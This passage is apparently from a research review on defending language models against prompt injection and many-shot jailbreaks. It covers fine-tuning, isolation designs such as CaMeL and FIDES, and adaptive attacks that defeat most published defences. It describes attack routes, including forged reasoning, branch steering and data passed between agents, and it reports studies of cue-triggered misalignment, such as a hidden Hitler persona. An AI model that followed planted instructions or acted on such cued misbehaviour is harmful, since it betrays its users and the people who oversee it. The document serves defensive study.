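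On a logarithmic plot, the original model's many-shot curve sloped downward, so more examples made the harmful reply more likely. With invented tags, the slopes on four sets of attacks were −0.022, −0.003, −0.007 and −0.013 before training, and −0.013, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.005 after. On three of the four sets, adding examples no longer helped the attacker. Two of those three came from collections of harmful questions that the training hadn't used. With 48 examples of insults under the real tags, a judge model rated 4% of the original model's replies appropriate, compared with 100% after training.

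The training seemed to leave ordinary in-context learning intact. When given up to 64 examples of a task that involved labelling sequences of ones and zeros, with no explanation, the model did about as well as before. It also refused fewer harmless requests. This is evidence against the strongest version of Millière's argument, that a developer can't limit learning from bad examples without also limiting useful learning.

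However, labelling digits is easy to tell apart from answering harmful questions. A better test would have a user teach the model a blunt tone, a fictional character or an unusual rule by example, because permitted and forbidden learning look most alike in those cases. The training also changed the model's style somewhat. In long, ordinary conversations, one judge preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the trained model's 22%.

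The model's context window was 8,192 tokens, which limited most attacks to 48 examples, whereas Anthropic used hundreds. On the set where the curve still sloped downward, Ackerman and Panickssery project that attacks would start working again at about 256 examples. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's result mainly to the invented tags in their training data, and say that without these the trained model didn't generalise beyond its training set. They also suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model resists some attacks because it can't make sense of unfamiliar tags, so a larger model might benefit less from removing the real tags.

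They also tried adding vectors to the model's internal activations to mark text as the user's or the assistant's, much like the role marks in redesigned transformers. Fine-tuning alone reduced override by example in this experiment, and no version with the vectors reliably did better. When they first gave the model exercises that depended on reading the vectors, it learned some perfectly, but the skill didn't help it refuse many-shot attacks.

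*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one fixed example of safe behaviour when the model is in use, instead of training the model. In Anthropic's tests, placing refusals before a many-shot attack helped only a little, so a single example would need a much stronger effect than those refusals had.

### Changing what the model learns first

All of these methods start with a pretrained model that has already learned to imitate many kinds of speaker. A developer could instead filter harmful text out of the pretraining data, rewrite it, or add text in which AI systems behave well. In terms of the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, this would make the model's bad component rarer, but an attacker could make up for that with a modest number of extra examples. Changes to pretraining would therefore help much more if they removed the bad component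 completely, or made each example weaker evidence for it, than if they only made it rarer.

Filtering pretraining data can also target dangerous knowledge, but *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained on filtered data could still use such knowledge when the context supplied it. Filtering therefore doesn't help much if an attacker overrides the model's instructions and also provides the missing information, for example through a web search. It can make some overrides less harmful, but not less frequent, because it only limits what the model can contribute from its own weights.

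A training regime might also change how much a model relies on its weights relative to its context. The handwriting experiments by Chan and colleagues showed that the distribution of the training data can affect this balance. Berczi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned persona became much harder to change through context after more passes over the data.

A developer could in principle use the same effect to make good norms harder to shift, but it would be hard to do this only for norms that the context should not be able to change. The same system prompt may contain a rule that the model should adopt and a web page whose instructions it should ignore. A model that generally relied more on its weights would resist both.

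### Reasoning before the answer

If safety training mostly affects the beginning of a reply, a developer can train the model to begin with something more useful than a stock refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation, then a decision, before it answers. The differences between the trained and untrained models spread across the assessment, peak near the decision and fade in the answer. Safety still depends on an early part of the output, but the model can consider the whole conversation before it commits to a reply.

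*ShallowDefend* claims that this removes the single point of attack that a shallow refusal creates. That claim may be too strong, because the trained and untrained models become nearly identical again after the decision. Inserting a false decision might therefore work much like inserting a compliant opening. Reasoning can help a model notice a conflict, but it also gives an attacker a new style to imitate, as Ye and colleagues did successfully with forged reasoning.

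### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

A training regime may also appear to remove misbehaviour that still occurs in particular contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, using models that had learned bad conduct through fine-tuning. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, can make it misbehave on quite different subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

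Dubiński and colleagues tested three ways to prevent it. In the simplest, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code, they were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

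The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest consisted of safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

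The second intervention was to train on good data after the bad data. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o's misalignment on the standard questions fell almost to zero. With the code-like format, it was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%. Further training had removed most of the misalignment, though the standard questions understated how much remained.

The third, called inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected or acceptable. This is meant to make the model attribute the behaviour to the instruction and not learn it as a general trait. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that taught GPT-4.1 to adopt a Hitler persona whenever a question carried a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to such questions. With it, seven of ten training runs produced the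 persona in at most 1% of answers. Putting the inoculation instruction back into the context raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some instructions that had the opposite meaning, and some that shared only a few words with the original, also brought the persona back. The results varied a lot between training runs, and with a different inoculation instruction, far fewer cues brought the persona back.

In another experiment, training the model on its own answers reduced the effect, from 21.6% to 11.6% for GPT-4.1 when the context repeated the inoculation instruction. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced it, but neither measure eliminated it.

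These experiments differ from an ordinary jailbreak because fine-tuning had already put the bad behaviour into the weights, and the context only determined whether it appeared. A user couldn't see this difference, and could trigger the behaviour by accident because the cue can be innocent. Real training data may well contain some bad examples among many good ones, and Dubiński and colleagues warn that this mixture could produce the same conditional behaviour.

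A standard test asks the eight questions 100 times each. If none of the questions contains a cue, repeating them more often wouldn't show how the model behaves when a cue is present. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 822 prompts on 12 combinations of model and bad training data. They found that the misbehaviour was worst on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the bad data. The average correlation between a prompt's distance from the bad data and misbehaviour was −0.73. A developer with access to the training data could therefore look for failures on prompts similar to it, but an outside tester usually couldn't.

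That method may not help with failures that come from the context alone. The same study found no relationship with distance when the model's bad persona came from a prompt rather than fine-tuning. This is another reason not to treat learning from context as just a temporary form of fine-tuning.

Good behaviour can be conditional too. A model that learns to refuse many-shot attacks with real role tags may have learned to refuse only that format, and Ackerman and Panickssery's experience with invented tags suggests this happens. A model that resists attacks resembling its training data may therefore have learned a general rule, or may only have learned to recognise the test.

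### How robust are the latest models?

Developers now combine several of these methods, and the best models are much harder to hijack than they were at the start of 2026. Published attack success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts, what the model is doing and whether additional safeguards are on. The table shows results from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and Opus 4.8, as reported by VentureBeat.

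| Model and task | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

A single figure for a model's resistance to prompt injection can be very misleading. On the graphical task, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, but in a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. Opus 4.8 had a fairly good result in coding, but its hijacking rate in a web browser was about 31% before safeguards.

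Opus 5, from July, did considerably better. According to its system card, quoted in Schneier's (2026) *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, and at least one of 15 succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. It also notes that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

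A success rate of 0.2% can still matter if an attacker can try many times. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, and at least one of 200 would succeed about 33% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios resist every attack, and the measured rate for 15 attempts was lower than the 3% estimate. But an attacker can send an email to thousands of agents at almost no cost.

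In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test. It also warned that the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. In the agent tests, without Anthropic's product safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. A model can therefore get better at resisting instructions in third-party text while getting worse at refusing harmful requests from users.

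Developers have improved unevenly, according to independent tests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested 15 different injection attacks, which compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These models differ in size, training and perhaps architecture, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most. All of these injection figures also measure attacks that plant orders in material the model reads, so they don't show how well the models resist hundreds of bad examples.

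Improvements from training can also disappear in a later model. OpenAI says in its GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries after it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Because a language model's learned resistance isn't guaranteed to carry over to the next version, developers have to train and test it again with each release, whereas parameterised queries still keep commands and data separate in new versions of a database.

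## Can a design larger than one language model rule the failure out?

An agent can have protection similar to a parameterised query's if one language model chooses the actions and another reads the untrusted text. The second model may still follow instructions in that text, but it has no tools to act on them.

### Planning before reading

Simon Willison proposed this split in 2023 as the "dual LLM pattern". A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, such as one that sends email, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers without showing them to the privileged model.

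CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, implements the pattern as a program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the privileged model first writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the plan and calls the quarantined model to extract information from documents. An instruction hidden in a document can change the value of a variable but can't add a line to the program. The interpreter also tags every value the agent handles and checks the tags against written policies before each tool call.

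Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a related design called FIDES, which plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES puts the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can query a quarantined model about the contents or open the variable and read them. If the planner opens the variable, FIDES treats everything the planner does afterwards as influenced by untrusted text.

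Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. One says whether the data is trusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The other lists who may read it. If the agent derives z from x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Before a tool call, ordinary code checks these labels against policies. One policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. Another allows the agent to send data only to people on that data's list of readers. The labels resemble the role marks that some redesigned transformers use, but here code outside the model enforces them.

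### One email task, step by step

Suppose Hana asks her agent to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to Tom on Slack. FIDES would handle it like this:

1. The planner, which has seen only Hana's request, calls the email tool. FIDES labels the emails untrusted, stores them in a variable and gives the planner its name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the contents. The summary goes into a second variable, also labelled untrusted.
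3. The planner calls the Slack tool, with Tom as the recipient and the second variable as the message.
4. The policy code confirms that the choice of tool and recipient came from Hana. It then puts the summary in place of the variable's name and sends the message.

If one of the emails contained a planted instruction, the summary might be wrong, but the agent would still send only one message, to Tom.

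The list of readers can also prevent a leak when there is no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an agent answering Alex's email. Priya has sent him a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the people allowed to read any reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't reply to Marco without asking Alex first.

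A harder request is to create a calendar event only if one of the emails proposes a meeting, because the planner then has to know something about the emails. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and a policy may let the planner act on that answer because one bit is too small to contain an instruction. However, a deceptive email could still make the answer yes.

### What the design guarantees

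In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can only follow paths in a fixed plan made from trusted information. Untrusted text may affect which of those paths the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. The guarantee doesn't depend on a model recognising attacks, so it holds even for attacks nobody has thought of. This is close to an architectural fix for the whole system, but the quarantined model itself is as easy to override as before.

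Planning first blocks many attacks by itself. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined 144 pairs of tasks and attacks from the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard test of how agents handle planted instructions. In 97 of the pairs, the attack needed a tool call that the user's task would never include. For example, a plan to summarise recent transactions has no step that sends money.

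The guarantee about secrets is weaker. A strict standard, noninterference, requires that two runs differing only in secret data look the same to an outsider. Costa and colleagues prove only explicit secrecy, which prevents secret data from flowing directly to an outsider but doesn't prevent the outsider from inferring something about it from the agent's choices. If an agent writes to a bank only when the user's balance is low, the bank learns something about the balance even if the message contains no figures.

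CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes, so a variable that keeps its old value because the program skipped a branch can reveal a secret and still be labelled public. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language and proved that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference. They checked the proof by computer, and it covers the same interpreter that calls the language model.

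### What does the isolation cost?

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using GPT-4o. After they removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so the variables alone did not stop every attack. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

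| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks reduced the number of tasks completed, and hiding text in variables recovered part of that loss except in travel. There, the policies already allowed most of the necessary tools, and GPT-4o often used the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

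CaMeL similarly reduced task completion in other groups' tests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack. In *Twin Agent* (2026), which tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60 tasks, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 41.5% to zero and task completion from 61.9% to 30.9%. Both groups adapted CaMeL or reduced its retries, so its developers might have got somewhat better results. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, turning on CaMeL's policy checks roughly halved its completion rate, to 18 of 48 runs.

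CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without its data policies, so the full design would probably lower completion further. Millière's trade-off between usefulness and robustness still applies, but the losses are mostly in tasks where untrusted text has to affect what the agent does.

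In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that these comparisons are unfair to the secure designs, because in practice ordinary agents also stop to ask for permission and benchmarks don't count those interruptions. They extended FIDES so that the planner knows the policies and can plan around them. The extended version completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without human approval and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

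Their agent can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This relies on the user to notice if one of the jobs is malicious.

Information-flow designs have started to reach products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework, and GitHub's command-line coding assistant also has experimental support for it. The Agent Framework treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it, so one omission could let untrusted text through even if the policy code works perfectly.

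### Several agents, or a screen

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents all used CaMeL. A database agent returned information about job applicants to a coordinating agent, which asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator's plan put the summary inside its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent therefore trusted an instruction planted in the database and sent the applicants' data to an outside address.

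Their solution sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and an interpreter stops data from entering the instruction channel. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with the separate channels. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so these attacks were probably too weak to be a good test of the strongest models.

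Agents that operate a screen present a different problem, because the planner has to write its plan without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible situations. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Agents using these plans kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) says it is still an open problem how a planner that can't see the screen should recover from a situation it didn't foresee.

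An attacker can also exploit branches already in the plan. If a web page shows a fake cookie notice, the model that looks at the screen may lead the agent to click on it. The agent stays within its plan but ends up on the attacker's site. Data policies can restrict who receives an email, but they are hard to apply to clicks, because what a click does depends on what is on the screen.

### Failures that isolation leaves in place

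FIDES treats replying to the user as harmless, so a planted instruction can still make a summary false, empty or abusive. If Hana reads in her summary that a supplier's bank details have changed, she may pay the wrong account herself.

These designs also treat the user's input as trusted. A jailbreak goes directly to the privileged model, where training is the only defence. The same is true of most override by example, because examples that a user types into the request are trusted too. Isolation keeps examples in a web page away from the privileged model, but they can still change how the quarantined model summarises or judges the page. A typical design also treats the agent's own earlier replies as trusted, so it would not detect drift either.

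Isolation is hardest when the user wants the agent to do what a document says. Costa and colleagues count 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. Garby and colleagues' agent failed in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked it to make a payment according to a file that the attacker had changed. Labels can't help with this, because the original file and the altered one come from the same place.

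In some cases, control-flow integrity gives little protection, as CaMeL's handling of a similar task shows. The user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it required. The plan was fixed before the agent read anything, as the guarantee requires, but it let the file's author choose the actions.

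### Fixed costs in place of a prompt

Isolation still relies on a language model to write the plan. In 2022, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a more radical change that he later called objective-driven AI. His system would search for the actions whose predicted outcomes best meet its objectives.

An encoder turns what the system perceives, x, into an internal description of the situation, s₀. A world model F predicts how each action a would change that situation:

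s₀ = Enc(x),  sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

The system then looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

Σ [C(sₜ) + G(sₜ)]

where C measures how far the situation is from completing the task, and G is a set of guardrail terms that make dangerous situations expensive. The designers fix the guardrails, and nothing the system reads can rewrite them. LeCun expects this to make such a system safer than a language model, which can produce any text that its context makes likely.

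LeCun's design addresses the cause of override by example quite directly. A language model uses the same computation to learn about the world from examples and to infer from them how the speaker behaves. In LeCun's design, a hundred examples of bad conduct could change what the world model predicts, but not what the guardrails penalise. If that worked, the system could keep learning from its context without learning new norms.

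But the guardrails act on the situation as the system perceives it. Suppose a warehouse robot picks the route with the lowest penalty. A short route has a penalty of 2 and a long one has a penalty of 5, and a guardrail adds 100 to any route with a person in the way. If the robot sees someone on the short route, it compares 102 with 5 and goes the long way. If an unusual jacket hides that person from its camera, the same guardrail adds nothing, so the robot compares 2 with 5 and drives at the person.

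Norms about language would be harder still to protect. No sensor measures whether a message is deceptive or reveals a secret, so a guardrail would need a learned judge, and an attacker could write text to mislead it. The system also has to accept tasks from users, so the cost C must depend on what they ask for. If a language model translates the request into a cost, the context can override that model too, and only the guardrails would limit the result.

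*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that planning can fail even when the world model predicts physical consequences accurately, because the designers may have left a hazard out of the cost function. Prediction errors can also make planning fail, since a planner that compares thousands of options and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost will tend to pick one whose cost it has underestimated.

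Researchers have built parts of this design. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned a world model from video. After further training on robot recordings, it planned a robot arm's movements by minimising the distance between the predicted scene and a picture of the goal. The experiments measured whether the arm completed its task. They included no guardrails against misuse and no attacker, so they don't test whether the design resists manipulation.

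### Prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, wants to remove the goals altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes his proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without acting in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, with an explicit measure of uncertainty. Its training objective would not depend on interacting with the world, so training would never reward it for getting people to do something.

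Bengio has several uses in mind, including as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before an agent takes an action a, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm given the data D:

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(theory | D) · P(harm | theory, a)

The sum covers all the theories under consideration, and the software would block the action if the total were too high.

There is reason to expect a system that explains what it observes to resist manipulation, because it has no goal for an order to redirect. To such a system, an order in an email is evidence that somebody wrote it, perhaps to steal money. Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the system if it treats bad text only as evidence about the text's author, never about the system's own character.

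The attacker can still choose the evidence. Suppose an agent wants to pay an invoice, and the Scientist AI assigns a 90% probability to the invoice being genuine and 10% to it being fake. Suppose also that paying has a 1% chance of causing harm if the invoice is genuine and a 95% chance if it is fake. With these invented numbers, the overall chance of harm is 10.4%, and a limit of 5% blocks the payment. If the attacker makes a better forgery and the probability of a fake falls to 2%, the chance of harm falls to about 2.9% and the payment goes through, even though the system has reasoned correctly at each step. A user could also ask it a dangerous question and get an accurate answer, unless some further rule prevented that.

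The 2025 paper is a proposal and includes no experiment that tests a Scientist AI in a hostile context. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop the idea.

Some experiments have used language models to predict the consequences of an agent's actions, which is loosely similar to both proposals. *SafePred* (2026) reports that such predictions made computer-using agents safer, but the predictions were only as good as the predictor's reasoning and the written safety policy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving the predictions more influence did not steadily improve safety and sometimes reduced task completion. Because the predictors were language models, these results are only weak evidence about either design.

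### A proof, an argument and a measured rate

The evidence for these designs is hard to compare with the figures developers publish for their models. A measured attack success rate applies to the system as it runs, including any mistakes in its code, but only to the attacks tried. Garby and colleagues note that resisting all 141 runs of 47 task-and-attack pairs shows at best that the true resistance rate is between 92.4% and 100%. Even that range holds only if later attacks resemble the ones in the test.

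A proof can cover every attack that fits its definitions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers agents that fix their plan first and lose certain tools as soon as they read untrusted text. If the agent permanently loses every tool that a planted order could call, an injection reveals nothing that the attacker couldn't have learned from the same agent with a model that never follows planted orders. This holds however readily the model follows such orders, provided that each one triggers only one tool call and that whether the model follows it doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.

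The definitions can still exclude things users care about. Dongol leaves out attacks that make an agent do damage without leaking anything. His standard also accepts an agent sending out the user's calendar on a planted instruction, because the attacker could have obtained it with an ordinary meeting request. An agent whose software refuses every tool call would meet the standard, so someone still has to measure whether the agent is useful.

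The case for objective-driven AI or a Scientist AI is so far a design argument. It gives a reason to expect a class of failures to disappear, which a low attack success rate can't do, but it depends on components that nobody has shown to work under attack. LeCun's argument requires a perception system that an attacker can't fool, and Bengio's requires a predictor that doesn't trust forged evidence too much. Both components would have to be learned from data, and neither argument includes an estimate of how often they would fail.

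## What evidence would tell an architectural fix from a patch?

A fix and a good patch would both produce a low attack success rate, so other tests are needed to tell them apart. By definition, a fix removes the cause of a class of failures, so an otherwise identical model without the fix should still fail. In the fixed model, the failures shouldn't return with more examples, more attack attempts or a new kind of override. Whatever caused them inside the model should be gone, and the improvement should last when developers enlarge or retrain it. The model must also still learn from its context, because one that ignored everything it read would pass most of the other tests.

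### The same model without the change

A matched control is a model with the same data, size and training as the new one, but without the new component. The control should do clearly worse if the component caused the improvement, and should improve almost as much if new training data caused it.

In *Semantic Overlays*, Penman (2026) ran several such controls on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid with attention in every fourth layer. Penman left the model's weights unchanged and added small trained networks, called overlays, at every layer but the first. The software around the model marks untrusted text, and the overlays alter the model's internal representation of that text so that the model treats any orders in it as content. The controls learned from the same examples in other ways. In the table, a high separation score means the model obeys requests in its instructions but not in data. The last two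 columns show attack success rates.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Separation | Usefulness | TensorTrust hijacking | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuned, no marks | 97.8% | 63.8% | 11.6% | 14.4% |
| Fine-tuned, special tokens as marks | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Preference training (SecAlign) | 95.4% | 14.7% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| One fixed vector per layer on marked text | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% | 2.9% |
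| Overlays | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% | 0.5% |

The fine-tuned model with no marks (second row) reached 98% separation, so the overlays can't be credited with the whole rise from 24% to 99%. The separation test resembles the training data, so the model could do well on it without information about where each piece of text came from. On AlpacaFarm, whose attacks were less like the training data, the model with special tokens did much better than the one with no marks. The overlays' main advantage over fine-tuning with special tokens was in usefulness, not security. However, Penman didn't let attackers forge the special tokens, which favours the special-token control.

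Matching two models is hard, as the control without attention in Li's experiment showed. Identical training settings can also make the comparison unfair, because a learning rate that works well for one kind of layer may work badly for another. A reasonable solution is to choose settings by how well the trained models predict held-out text, as Zverev and colleagues did. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so each version needs several runs.

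### What happens as examples accumulate

For override by example, the many-shot curve gives a more precise test. Leaving out the floor K, the formula is −log p = C·n^(−α), where p is the probability of the harmful reply after n examples. Suppose an attack counts as successful once −log p falls to 1 nat, which means a probability of about 37%. Solving for n gives

n = C^(1/α)

The table applies this to some invented values.

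| Change to the model | C | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Intercept doubled | 12 | 0.5 | 144 |
| Exponent halved | 6 | 0.25 | 1,296 |
| Exponent reduced to zero | 6 | 0 | No number is enough |

A patch raises the intercept, so the attacker needs more examples, whereas a fix makes the curve flat or gives it a floor. Halving the exponent helps much more than doubling the intercept, but enough examples will still work. At about 125 tokens per example, roughly the length *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* assumes in one projection, 1,296 examples take up 162,000 tokens, which fits easily in a million-token window.

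The K in the full formula sets the floor. If K is 3, the probability of the harmful reply cannot exceed about 5%, however long the prompt is. The model can still give the reply when the curve is flat. With C = 6 and α = 0, it does so about once in 400 attempts, which may be too often if the reply is dangerous and attempts are easy to repeat.

Researchers need to measure the curve at several lengths, because a patch and a deeper change can look the same at a single length. An intercept of 36 with the original exponent puts the threshold at 1,296 examples, and so does halving the exponent with the original intercept. At 10,000 examples, however, the reply would have a probability of about 70% with the high intercept and 55% with the halved exponent.

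The curve can mislead in both directions. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* flattened it in an ordinary transformer by fine-tuning alone. With the real role tags, extra examples even made the harmful reply slightly less likely on one set of questions from outside the training data. A flat curve is therefore not proof of an architectural change, and that one covered only 48 examples. When the real role tags were removed, the original model's curve still sloped downward on all four sets, but the attacks failed on three of them at the longest length tested. The curve also tracks particular harmful replies, so a model could become less likely to give those but more likely to give other harmful ones. Counting actual failures alongside the probabilities would catch this.

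### An attacker who keeps trying

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who adapted to them. Three defences change the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO), and three train the model (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign). Four use a separate detector (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor), and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about (Data Sentinel and MELON). The original papers for most of the twelve reported attack success rates near zero.

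The table shows results on AgentDojo. "Fixed" is the benchmark's standard attack. "Adaptive" is an automated search that could query the defended system up to 800 times.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
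| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it couldn't have shown whether any of these defences helped. The adaptive search revealed differences, but it still succeeded nearly half the time against the best combinations.

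The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign reported an attack success rate of 2%, but adaptive attacks raised it to 96%. The rate reached 98% for RPO and 100% for Circuit Breakers, and the attacks on StruQ and Data Sentinel worked in every case tried. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with them.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and participants beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, at least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. Most individual submissions failed, and only about 1% to 2% worked against GPT-5 with MELON. A defence can therefore block most attempts and still be beaten by someone in every scenario.

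Later work found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports it for every type of defence it tested on Llama 3.1 8B. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defended configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that leaked no secrets, in 15,000 attacks, was a filter in ordinary code that checked replies before the user saw them. Such a filter is possible because a program can search a reply for a known secret, but it would be much less useful against bad advice.

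None of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* changed the model's architecture, so the study doesn't show that an architectural change would fail too. Penman's overlays are a better test. They cut the success rate of AlpacaFarm's fixed attacks to 0.5%, but an attacker with access to the weights succeeded on 72% of 50 items. After Penman trained the overlays against such attacks, the rate was still 14%. In a separate test, another model rewrote the planted instructions without access to the weights, and attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time with the overlays and 97% without them. The overlays make attacks much harder but don't remove the failure, because the model's response to the mark still depends partly on the marked text, which the attacker writes, even though the attacker can't remove the mark.

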